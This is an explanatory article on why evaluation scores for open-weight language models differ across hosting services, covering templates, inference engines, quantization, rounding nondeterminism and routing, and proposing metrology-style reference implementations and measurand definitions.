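# Designing reference implementations so that evaluations of open-weight AI models can be compared across hosts

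## Why one set of weights can have many scores

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone may download and run. Developers such as OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish such models, and other companies sell access to them. A host is any organisation that runs a model and answers requests to it, whether that is the developer, a third party or an evaluator testing the model. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of hosting services, reports that two popular models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, typically have 20 or more hosts each, and many of those hosts sell two or more versions of the same model.

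Evaluators usually report a test result as a score for the model, although the test ran on one host's version of it. Another host running the same weights may produce a different score. To address this, an evaluator can compare any host against a reference implementation, which is a fully specified, runnable version of the model and all the software around it. To design one, an evaluator has to know what besides the weights affects the score, and the simplest way to find out is to follow one request.

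### The path of a request

Suppose an evaluator wants to ask gpt-oss-120b a question from GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The evaluator's test software puts the question and its four possible answers in a prompt. It adds settings, such as the maximum reply length, and sends everything to an API (application programming interface), through which a service accepts requests from other software.

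That address may belong to a router, a service that passes each request on to one of several hosts. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes how one widely used router chooses a host. By default, it picks one at random for each request, with odds that send most of the traffic to hosts with a good mix of price, speed and reliability. These odds shift within minutes as conditions change. If a host fails, the router retries the request on another. Users can restrict requests to named hosts, to a given numerical precision, or to hosts that support every setting in the request, but none of these restrictions is on by default. An evaluator who keeps the defaults and sends 198 questions may well get a score averaged over a changing mix of hosts.

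The host uses a chat template to turn the messages and any tool definitions into the exact sequence that the model takes as input. The template inserts markers that show where the instructions end and the user's turn begins. Developers train each model on one such format. According to Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, any other format usually causes "severe, silent performance degradation", meaning that the model still answers, but worse, and no error message appears. A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number.

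An inference engine is the software that loads the weights and generates text. Two common engines are vLLM and SGLang. The engine uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Hosts can choose the precision of this arithmetic. The BF16 format uses 16 bits per number, FP8 uses 8, and MXFP4 uses roughly 4. Storing or computing the numbers at lower precision, known as quantization, saves memory and money.

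Decoding settings then determine how the engine picks a token from those probabilities. At a temperature of zero it picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures make the choice more random. The engine adds the chosen token to the sequence before predicting the next one, so one different choice early on can change the rest of the answer. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) kept the weights, precision, prompts and hardware fixed and changed only the engine, which shifted one model's score on a mathematics test by 16.6 percentage points.

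The model outputs a single stream of tokens. A reasoning model such as gpt-oss-120b writes out its working before its answer, and a parser has to separate the two. When the model tries to use a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator, a tool parser converts the model's text into a structured call that other software can execute. If the parser misses a call, the evaluator's software records that the model failed to call the tool. The host may also run filters that block certain questions or answers, and it may cut the reply off at its own length limit. The evaluator's software then picks out a letter from A to D in the text it receives and compares it with the answer key.

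An evaluator tests a served configuration, which is the weights together with everything the host adds. Li, He and colleagues (2026) use a similar notion, the "service object", in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* Their definition lists the model variant, host, protocol, context window (how much text the model can take in at once), price, speed, reliability and time of measurement. The time matters because a host can replace its engine overnight and keep selling the model under the same name.

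### Test set-up and model access

Two scores for the same weights can differ for reasons other than the host. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of model developers, divides the evaluation process into benchmark set-up and model access. Set-up covers the prompt, the agent software, the agent's environment and the scoring. Access covers the API, the router, the host and how the host deploys the model. Decoding settings fall between the two, because the evaluator requests them but the host may not apply them.

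Even a simple test can be set up in different ways. Epoch AI compared four public software packages that run GPQA-Diamond and found a different prompt in each, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1. It then ran gpt-oss on the test with various prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about twelve answers on 198 questions. The difference was not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw about as much variation when it repeated a single implementation. The prompt may still affect scores, but a test of this size can't separate its effect from chance.

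Set-up matters far more when the model works as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, the choice of scaffold (the software that runs the agent and gives it tools) made a difference of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. The environment can also fail. OpenAI managed to run only 477 of the 500 problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. Still, the evaluator controls all of this, and can publish the prompt and scaffold for others to reuse.

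The way evaluators access a model is harder to specify, and the request format alone can change the score. Epoch AI cites the developer MiniMax, which reported that scores on tau-bench, a test that simulates conversations with users, differed by 23 points between its own API and the common OpenAI-style one. But for open models, Epoch AI considers the host the biggest source of variance. It ran five of them on GPQA-Diamond, four times per host, changing only the host, and every model's scores differed between hosts. The widest published range is for GLM-4.6, which was new at the time. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives the figures from Epoch AI's chart as around 80% at the best hosts and below 40% at the worst.

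Part of the 40-point gap reflects whether a host answered at all. Several hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty replies. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer. A customer would want to know about these failures, but an evaluator measuring what GLM-4.6 can do would not count them, and Epoch AI normally clears such errors before it publishes a score.

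Other faults did change the answers. Some hosts cut replies off well below the length they advertised. Requests sent through OpenRouter to Amazon Bedrock lost their reasoning effort setting, which controls how long gpt-oss works on a problem, so low, medium and high effort performed the same. Hosts also did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6 than with the older Qwen3, which is unfortunate because evaluators most want results in the first days after a release.

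### gpt-oss-120b across its hosts

The best-known demonstration of the problem dates from August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and the services that sell them, ran the model on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) 32 times through each of eleven hosts, with reasoning effort set to high. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) gives the median scores on two dates five days apart. The table shows these scores alongside the accuracy figures that Artificial Analysis showed in November 2026. The later figures come from different tests and express each host's result as a percentage of a reference deployment's, so only the order of the hosts is comparable.

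| Host | AIME score, 15 August 2025 | AIME score, 20 August 2025 | Percentage of reference, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92% |
| DeepInfra | 93.3% | 93.3% | 98% |
| Fireworks | 93.3% | 93.3% | not listed |
| Nebius (Base) | 93.3% | 93.3% | 102% |
| Novita | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% | 97% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
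| Amazon Bedrock | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed | not listed |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% | 78% |

The exam has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and Parasail's median run is one problem behind the leaders. Azure was four problems behind because, as a Microsoft employee explained, it had been running an old version of vLLM that did not apply the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at medium. Microsoft fixed this, and Azure joined the leaders within days. CompactifAI, by contrast, sells heavily compressed versions of open models, so it was arguably offering a different model under the original's name.

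The hosts ranked differently on other tests. Durner notes in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that a different host led on each of the three tests Artificial Analysis ran at the time, and that Amazon Bedrock trailed the leader on GPQA-Diamond by 6.3 points.

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis changed its method and introduced an Endpoint Accuracy Index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It runs the official weights on its own machines as a reference and sets that result at 100%. The index combines tests of tool calling, hard reasoning and recall from long documents. On tool calling, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% where the reference scored 37%, a gap that a mathematics exam without tools could not have revealed.

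Scores still vary between hosts. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* showed hosts at between 70% and 101% of the reference in August 2026. By November the range was 78% to 104% across the 15 hosts in Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. This may not be an improvement, because the set of hosts and one of the tests had changed. The change in the hosts' ranking stands out more. Amazon Bedrock has risen from near the bottom in 2025 to the top, while Together AI has moved in the opposite direction. Google Vertex has stayed low throughout.

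The size of the problem varies a good deal among newer models. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, all 11 hosts scored 95% to 101% of the reference. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covers 28 versions sold by 24 hosts. Twenty-two scored 95% to 99% of the reference, three scored 67%, 73% and 77%, and three had no score. Price was no guide to the score, since the version at 67% was the most expensive, at $34.52 per task, while the cheapest, at $0.45, reached 96%. An evaluator who picks a host for GLM-5.3 without checking will probably get a score close to the reference, but has perhaps a one-in-eight chance of getting one that is far too low.

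### What the score is for

How much such an error matters depends on the kind of evaluation. A capability evaluation measures how well a model performs a task, such as solving mathematics problems. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would cause serious harm, such as developing cyber exploits. A safeguard evaluation tests whether the protections against harmful assistance still work when someone tries to bypass them.

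If a host cuts off long answers, a model's capability score comes out too low. This is more serious in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the model looks safer than it is and anyone can download the weights and run them without the fault. Some safeguards are also not in the weights. OpenAI adds protections around the models in its own products, and its *gpt oss* model card warns that others who deploy the model may need to add safeguards to match them. A high refusal rate on one host may therefore come from a filter that another host lacks.

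### Three ideas from metrology

Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard ways to make results from different laboratories comparable, and a blood test illustrates three of them. When two hospitals measure a patient's blood glucose with different machines, a doctor needs to know whether a difference between the readings comes from the patient or the machines.

Each hospital can check its machine with a reference standard, a sample whose glucose content a measurement institute has established. If the machine misreads that sample, it will misread patients' samples too. For an open-weight model, the equivalent of the sample is a reference implementation, and the equivalent of its established glucose content is a reference value, which is the score, with its uncertainty, that the reference implementation gets on a given test. The deployments that Artificial Analysis runs are an early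 version of this idea, and its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists the engine, precision, parsers and hardware behind each one.

The laboratory also draws up an uncertainty budget, a table of everything that could shift the reading: the volume of blood in the sample, the temperature of the room, the drift of the machine and the uncertainty of the reference standard. A rule combines the sizes of these entries into one figure for the final result. The budget for a model's score would include chance variation between runs, the limited number of questions and the differences between hosts. Leaving out an entry is a serious mistake, because more data on the others can't make up for it. Artificial Analysis ran the AIME 32 times on Azure, and another thousand runs would not have revealed that the reasoning effort was wrong. For this reason, metrologists distinguish repeatability, the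 spread when the same evaluator repeats a test on the same host under the same conditions, from reproducibility, the spread when the host or the evaluator changes.

In a proficiency test, an organiser sends portions of one blood sample to many laboratories and scores each laboratory's reading against an assigned value. This reveals hidden faults in a laboratory even when its own repeated readings agree perfectly. Similarly, several hosts or evaluators can run the same test on the same language model.

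Weights produce no text until someone supplies a template, an inference engine and decoding settings, and different reasonable choices give different scores. A model's score is therefore unlike a patient's blood glucose, which has a definite level whether or not anyone measures it. An evaluator who builds a reference implementation is partly deciding which score counts as correct.

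## Finding where served versions diverge

If a host's mathematics score comes out five points below the reference implementation's, the host may have a setting wrong, its arithmetic may round differently, or a router may have sent some of the questions elsewhere. An evaluator should check the settings first, because a wrong setting can lower the score by ten points or more on every run, often takes minutes to correct, and hides smaller effects until it is fixed. The evaluator should then check rounding, and leave the service around the model for last because it can be observed only from outside.

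### Settings that alter the prompt or the decoding

Pape and colleagues found their 16.6-point difference between inference engines in an experiment that held almost everything else constant. They ran five models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on five engines that anyone can install: vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama. Their reference was Hugging Face's transformers library for running models, which generated text at roughly a tenth of the other engines' speed on the largest models. They tested each model on four benchmarks: GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), GPQA-Diamond, SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

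Pape and colleagues applied the chat template themselves so that no engine could substitute its own, set the temperature to zero, and sent one request at a time. They repeated each test with 12 random seeds, the numbers used to start a program's random number generator.

On GSM8K, Qwen3 30B's scores on all five engines and the reference were within 0.1 points of each other. The widest gap was also on GSM8K, where DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, scored 78.5% on transformers and 61.9% on Ollama. Llama 3.1 8B also lost ten points on Ollama. These low scores were perfectly stable, and the DeepSeek model scored 61.9% with all 12 seeds. An evaluator using only Ollama would therefore have seen highly repeatable results and no sign of a problem.

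Two of Ollama's defaults explain most of this. For many models, the prompt should start with a special token, and Ollama added an extra one in front of the finished prompt, even in the mode meant to pass prompts through unchanged. LMDeploy did the same with the DeepSeek model. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again. Solving a mathematics problem involves repeating numbers and symbols, so the penalty probably made the model less likely to write correct steps. Pape and colleagues then removed one fault at a time and reran GSM8K.

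| Engine and model | As installed | Without the extra start token | Without the repetition penalty | Reference (transformers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 61.9% | 69.2% | 73.5% | 78.5% |
| Ollama, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.3% | 82.6% | 76.0% | 84.2% |
| LMDeploy, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 73.5% | 78.2% | does not apply | 78.5% |

For Llama, the two gains add up to 10.0 points, almost exactly the gap to the reference. On LMDeploy, the start token accounts for 4.7 of 4.9 points. For the DeepSeek model on Ollama, the gains add up to 19.0 points, more than the 16.6-point gap. The model probably got some questions wrong only when both faults were present, so correcting either fault fixed those answers, and they count towards both gains.

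The same faults mattered much less on GPQA-Diamond. Removing Ollama's start token let the DeepSeek model answer four more of the 198 questions correctly, removing the penalty added three, and removing LMDeploy's start token made no net difference. Qwen3 4B has no start token in its template, and removing the penalty did not change its total scores, so an evaluator who checked Ollama with that model alone would have found no problem.

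A fault of this kind changes the text of the answers as well as the score. On GPQA-Diamond, the DeepSeek model's answers on Ollama were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter than on the reference. Llama's answers on Ollama differed from the reference as early as the twelfth token. Comparing answer lengths and the position of the first different token takes a handful of prompts and can reveal a wrong setting before anyone runs a full test.

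When the model runs on someone else's machines, the evaluator must also check whether the host applied the requested settings. A missing reasoning-effort setting lowered gpt-oss-120b's scores on Azure, and a host can also fail to apply the requested temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, requested a temperature of zero on every call. DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model warns that setting the temperature causes no error but has no effect. OpenRouter accepted a request with an unsupported temperature, silently adjusted it, and returned a normal answer with a success code.

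An evaluator therefore can't rely on error messages. One simple check is to send the same prompt many times each at temperature zero and at a high temperature. If the answers vary equally at both temperatures, the host is probably ignoring the setting.

### Tracing tool-call failures in Kimi K2

Templates and parsers are harder to check than a single number, because a fault may affect only certain conversations. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a contributor to the engine tracked down three such faults. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, publishes a test that sends 4,000 requests to a host and counts the valid tool calls. On Moonshot's own API, the model made 1,286 tool calls, all valid. When the contributor ran the published weights on vLLM, the model made 248, of which 218 were valid. Most of the other requests ended in ordinary text, as they would if no tool were needed.

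To find the cause, the contributor bypassed vLLM's template handling by building each prompt separately with Kimi's own template and sending the finished text to a lower-level interface that passes it straight to the model. Most of the failures disappeared, so the weights and the arithmetic were fine, and the main fault was in how vLLM applied the template.

Kimi's template has an option that adds a marker to open the assistant's turn. As a security precaution, vLLM passes a template function only the options that the function declares by name. Kimi's function accepted this option through a catch-all parameter, so vLLM dropped it without a warning, and the prompt ended right after the user's message. The model then continued the conversation in plain text instead of replying as the assistant. Moonshot fixed this by declaring the option by name.

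Some errors remained in conversations that already contained tool calls. The text field beside an earlier call is often empty, and vLLM converted the empty text into a list, its standard internal format. Kimi's template could handle only plain text, so it inserted the list's code into the middle of the prompt. Moonshot changed the template to accept both formats.

Finally, vLLM's parser discarded entire tool calls when their labels were slightly wrong. Kimi's labels follow a fixed format, such as "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes wrote "search:2", which the parser couldn't handle. The model tended to make this mistake when the conversation history contained labels from another system. Moonshot's API avoids the problem by rewriting old labels before they reach the model, a step that inspecting the weights would not reveal.

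After the template fixes, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007), but roughly a quarter of the model's calls still failed. The contributor found that the model sometimes called tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were not offered in the current request. Moonshot's API blocks such calls with a component called the Enforcer, which lets the model generate only the names of tools on offer. Moonshot's perfect record therefore depends on both the weights and the Enforcer, and an evaluator who copies only the weights should not expect to match it.

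The contributor's method works for other models too. If a host accepts raw text, an evaluator can build the prompt independently. If the failures then go away, the template is at fault. If the raw output contains a sensible tool call that never reaches the evaluator's software, the parser is at fault. For the subtlest cases, the post recommends comparing the token IDs that enter the model, since prompts that look identical on screen can still differ.

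### How rounding changes an answer

Even with identical prompts and settings, two copies of a model can give different answers because computers round numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains this using numbers limited to three significant digits. Adding 1,230 and 23.4 should give 1,253.4, but the result has to be rounded to 1,250.

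Rounding after every step makes the order of addition matter. In the same three-digit arithmetic, adding 1,230 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,230, because each addition makes 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real formats keep more digits but behave the same way. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in shuffled order 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals.

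A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token it generates, and the order of addition depends partly on how busy the machine is. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, has many cores that work at the same time. An inference engine collects requests from several users and processes them as a batch. If the batch is large, each core can add up a complete list for one request. If the batch is small, the engine may split one list among several cores to keep them from sitting idle, then combine their subtotals. This adds the same numbers in a different order, which may change the rounding.

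In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) instead attributed the order to how the chip happens to schedule its parallel work. Thinking Machines quotes that explanation and disputes it. Its researchers ran the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and got identical results. They argue that the operations that compute a model's predictions always give the same result for the same batch, and that results vary because other people's traffic changes the batch. If they are right, an evaluator who runs a model alone with a fixed batch can get exact repeats, but a customer of a busy host can't get them just by setting the temperature to zero.

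That account is probably right about the main cause, but it doesn't cover every engine. In LMDeploy, Pape and colleagues found a scheduling race in the step that picks the next token, after the arithmetic is done. When two tokens tied for first place, the engine took whichever one a core happened to deliver. In some of their tests, vLLM's scores also varied between seeds, even with one request at a time.

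Most rounding differences have no visible effect, because the most probable token is usually far ahead of the next. They can change the output when two tokens are close in probability. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run of the same model on the same question put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. At a temperature of zero the model always picks the most probable token, so one answer continued with "know" and the other with "have", and the two diverged from there.

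Thinking Machines measured how often this happens on a server with default settings. It gave the 235-billion-parameter model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date of May 11, 1918. They first differed at the next token, where 992 began giving his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers changed the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. This change takes extra computing time, so designers of a reference implementation have to decide whether to include it.

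Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true, and a test would have marked both correct. But a flipped token is far more likely to change the result in a long chain of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at a temperature of zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The table gives the standard deviation of the score across those combinations, in percentage points, for two of the models. AIME'24 is the 2024 edition of the mathematics exam that Artificial Analysis used, and MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

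| Model and test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B (reasoning), AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B (reasoning), MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (no reasoning), AIME'24 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (no reasoning), MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 uses fewer of them for a number's digits and more for its range, so it rounds more coarsely. With FP32, which uses 32 bits, the differences almost vanish. On MATH500, more than 90% of the DeepSeek model's answers diverged at some point under BF16, compared with 2.2% under FP32. FP32 takes about twice the memory and time, so few hosts would offer it.

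The figure of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems on a 30-problem exam. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's scores varied by only about one point. Averaging repeated runs also reduces the variation. When Yuan and colleagues sampled tokens randomly at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged 16 runs on AIME'24, the DeepSeek model's BF16 average varied by 1.7 points between set-ups. With 64 runs, it varied by 0.4 points and FP32 was no steadier, so the remaining variation was probably due to chance.

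Pape and colleagues looked for engine features that might shift scores through rounding. Prefix caching, which saves computation by reusing work on the beginning of a prompt, changes how the engine divides up its sums. Switching it off raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA-Diamond score by seven questions on Ollama and lowered it by one on llama.cpp. Making LMDeploy break ties in a fixed way lowered the same model's score by seven questions. None of these features consistently raised or lowered scores. Small differences built up from layer to layer, with no single layer responsible.

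Differences between inference engines can still reverse a close comparison. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3 4B finished five questions ahead of the DeepSeek model on transformers but one question behind on LMDeploy. With the tie-breaking fixed, Qwen3 4B led by five questions on LMDeploy too. Because the ranking depended on how the engine broke ties, it is weak evidence of which model is better.

These patterns help an evaluator tell rounding from a wrong setting. Rounding tends to turn some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, so a host's total may hardly move. A wrong setting tends to lose more correct answers than it gains, and more runs won't restore the score. Comparing answers question by question is therefore more informative than comparing totals. For the DeepSeek model on GSM8K, Ollama's answers differed from the reference's on more than 360 of 1,319 questions, far more than a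 few near-ties would be likely to produce.

Quantization falls between the two. It happens in the arithmetic, but the host chooses it, and it alters the model's numbers in the same way on every run. Artificial Analysis lists it, along with custom GPU code and bugs, among the reasons hosts lose accuracy. An evaluator who suspects quantization can run the reference at the precision the host advertises. If the gap closes, precision is the likely cause. If it stays, the evaluator should look for a bug.

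### The service around the model

An evaluator who uses a host's API can't fix the batch size, inspect the engine or see which machine handled the request. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, measured how much outputs vary under these conditions. They used eight open-weight models to classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, a common task in political science. They sent each sentence 100 times through OpenRouter, which passed the requests to 33 hosts, and also ran five model configurations on their own hardware. They collected about a million classifications in total.

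Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of the sentences got the same label all 100 times. On the researchers' own hardware, at a temperature of zero, every repeat agreed. The task asks only for a label, so results can vary even when answers are short.

The router sent requests to different hosts, but for five of the eight models, using a single host would have removed less than half of the variation. The rest arose within individual hosts, probably in part because batch sizes changed. A host may also run one model on several kinds of hardware, or on machines with different versions of an engine, and these causes are hard to tell apart from outside.

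The choice of host still matters. For the other three models, differences between hosts contributed at least half of the variation, and repeating a test averages out only the random variation within a host.

*Same Prompt, Different Answer* also found a large gap between hosted and local models, using a stricter measure. In 4,104 experiments with fixed seeds and a temperature of zero, models behind an API reproduced their own output 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for local models. Two long answers can differ in wording and still reach the same conclusion, so these figures are better evidence about text than about scores.

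The evaluator should also confirm which host answered each request. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist re-examined an experiment on whether people can follow the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model. The experiment's configuration listed two hosts, but all the requests had gone to the same one. Anyone who read only the configuration would have thought the results averaged over both.

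A router can even change which model answers. OpenRouter's *Models & Routing* describes an optional setting that tries the next model on a list if the first is unavailable, over its rate limit or blocked by content moderation. This suits an application that can use an answer from any listed model, but in an evaluation it would mix two models' answers under one name and could replace a refusal with another model's reply. The record of each answer should therefore include the model and host that produced it.

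In their study of hosted open-model APIs, which covers the last three months of 2025, Li and colleagues describe further differences between hosts, including the size of the context window. A host that offers a shorter window than the developer may do well on short questions but fail every task above a certain length. Its scores drop suddenly at that length, whereas a weaker model's would usually decline more gradually. Hosts' published limits are unreliable, because some hosts did not behave as advertised.

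Hosts also differ in the request and reply formats they accept. Among 18 hosts, an average of 12.2 supported the OpenAI-style format for each model tested, and 3.6 supported Anthropic's format. An evaluator whose agent software needs the Anthropic format therefore has far fewer hosts to compare. Switching formats to reach more hosts could change the score, as MiniMax's 23-point difference between two request formats suggests.

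Some hosts also misreported errors. Web services attach a status code to every reply, and 200 means success. Some sent 200 with an empty reply, or with an error message in place of the answer. Test software that checks only the code would mark these replies as wrong answers and make the model look less capable. Other hosts reported faults on their own servers as mistakes by the customer, which could lead an evaluator to look for the bug in the wrong place. Evaluators can catch most of these problems by keeping the complete raw replies and reading the empty or very short ones before scoring.

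The study discloses a conflict of interest. Several of its authors work on the AI Ping team at QingCheng.AI, and the data came from AI Ping's service, which routes requests between hosts. A company in that business benefits from evidence that hosts differ and that routing saves money. The conflict matters most for the paper's estimate that routing cut the cost of one model by 37.8%. Other evaluators can easily check whether a host returns errors marked as successes, but they can't check how often this happened in the study, because the request logs are private and the paper gives only rough categories such as "very high".

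Li and colleagues also don't assume that two hosts offering the same model name run the same weights. A host may have fine-tuned the model, added a safety layer or redirected some requests to a related version, and none of this would show in the name. If an evaluator has matched every setting, allowed for rounding and read the raw replies but still finds a gap, they should consider that the host may be running a different model.

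## Deciding what the evaluation is meant to measure

Pape and colleagues looked for faults in inference engines by comparing them with the transformers library, and the vLLM contributor did so by comparing vLLM with Moonshot's own API. Both had to choose a version to treat as correct. An evaluator who builds a reference implementation must make the same choice, and the right one depends on what the evaluation is for.

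Metrologists call the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine the measurand. In the third edition of the field's standard vocabulary, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) illustrates the idea with a steel rod (JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand*). Steel expands as it warms, so "the length of the rod" is incomplete until someone names a temperature. If the length is specified at 20 °C and the workshop is at 23 °C, a machinist measures a slightly different length and has to correct for it.

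"The score of GLM-5.2" is incomplete in the same way, but it leaves out much more, including the test, precision, template, reasoning effort and whether an empty reply counts as a wrong answer. A fuller version would be "the average share of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions that the FP8 release of GLM-5.2 answers correctly in one attempt, over repeated runs with the developer's recommended settings, excluding failed requests". If two evaluators agree on this definition and get clearly different numbers, at least one of them has made a mistake, whereas both may be right if they agreed only to measure "the score of GLM-5.2".

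Three degrees of warming lengthen a one-metre steel rod by about 0.035 mm, and the machinist can subtract that because steel expands at a known rate. But no such formula converts a model's score at one precision into its score at another, so an evaluator who has tested the wrong configuration usually has to run the test again.

### Three measurands

According to JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.1 measurement*, measuring a quantity requires describing it in a way that suits the intended use of the result. People use evaluations of open-weight models in at least three ways, and each calls for a different measurand (the quantity to be measured).

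Someone comparing GLM-5.2 with other models wants to know how well the released weights perform when run as the developer intends. The quantity to measure is the score in the developer's configuration, without faults added by the host. But the developer's intentions can be hard to establish. For example, Moonshot's API for Kimi K2 depends on the Enforcer and other steps not included in the published weights. The evaluator has to decide whether such components belong to the configuration and record the decision.

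A company choosing where to buy access wants to know how a named host's service performs. The measurand is then the score on stated dates of the service as customers receive it. Empty replies and cut-off answers count against the host because customers get them. The dates matter because services change, as Azure's did when Microsoft corrected its reasoning-effort setting.

A government worried about cyberattacks wants to know the highest capability that any plausible user could obtain from the weights. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. They can then avoid a host's filters, write better prompts or train the model further. The evaluator must therefore say who counts as plausible, since a criminal with one rented server has fewer options than a state agency. Even then, a test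 can only show that the capability is at least as high as the score, because someone may later find a better method. This measurand fits the metrological model worst of the three, because the result depends partly on how hard the evaluator tries.

The three can give very different scores for the same weights, and all three scores could be correct. Suppose a host adds a filter that blocks exploit code. Its service may score close to zero on a test of exploit development, while the developer's configuration scores 20% and a version that someone has trained further scores 30%.

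### Specifying a configuration in five fields

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, a method for checking hosts from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, offer a compact way to write a configuration down. They describe what a host claims to serve as

C = (m, ν, q, φ, E)

The table explains each field, with examples of what it rules out.

| Field | What it specifies | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
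| m, model family | Which model the host offers | A different, perhaps cheaper, model under the advertised name |
| ν, version | The exact checkpoint, meaning one saved set of weights | An older release or a fine-tuned copy |
| q, precision | The number format, such as FP8 | A 4-bit copy sold as FP8 |
| φ, decoding and serving parameters | Settings such as temperature and reasoning effort | Medium effort in place of high, as on Azure, or Ollama's unrequested repetition penalty |
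| E, interface behaviour | How the API handles requests, replies and tool calls | A parser that discards usable tool calls, as vLLM's did with Kimi K2 |

To measure the developer's configuration, the evaluator fills in all five fields from the developer's documentation. To measure a named service, the evaluator fills in whatever the host advertises and adds the host's name and the dates. To measure the highest obtainable capability, the evaluator fixes only the family and starting version, then searches for the other choices that work best.

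The five fields don't include time, and a safeguard evaluator would want a separate entry for filters. Wu and colleagues account for time by modelling a host that can change between testing periods. A host with a mixed pool of machines may usually serve the advertised configuration but occasionally serve a much altered one, so a single afternoon's test could miss the problem.

A failed comparison doesn't show the evaluator which field is wrong. Wu and colleagues tested six third-party hosts of a DeepSeek model and found that the text from all six differed statistically from that of the official reference. The test could not show whether a host had changed the checkpoint or the precision, or whether the change was deliberate. It also covered only generated text, so a host could pass it and still mishandle tool calls.

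Wu and colleagues also consider a host that recognises test questions and sends them to the advertised model, but sends other requests to a cheaper one. They present this as a threat to plan for, and don't report catching a host doing it. It would matter most to someone measuring a named service, because they would be scoring a model that ordinary customers don't receive.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

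*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how these decisions look in practice. CAISI is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and evaluates AI models for national security risks. NIST has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the assessment is dated 8 July.

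CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud-based servers, using three types of GPU, rather than sending requests to Z.ai's API or any other host. It chose the FP8 weights over the unquantized FP16 ones because a listing on OpenRouter suggested that Z.ai itself served the FP8 version to users. CAISI also followed Z.ai's recommendations for the context window, reply length, temperature and system prompt, and let the model reason for as long as its settings allowed. Its capability scores therefore apply to the model in the developer's configuration.

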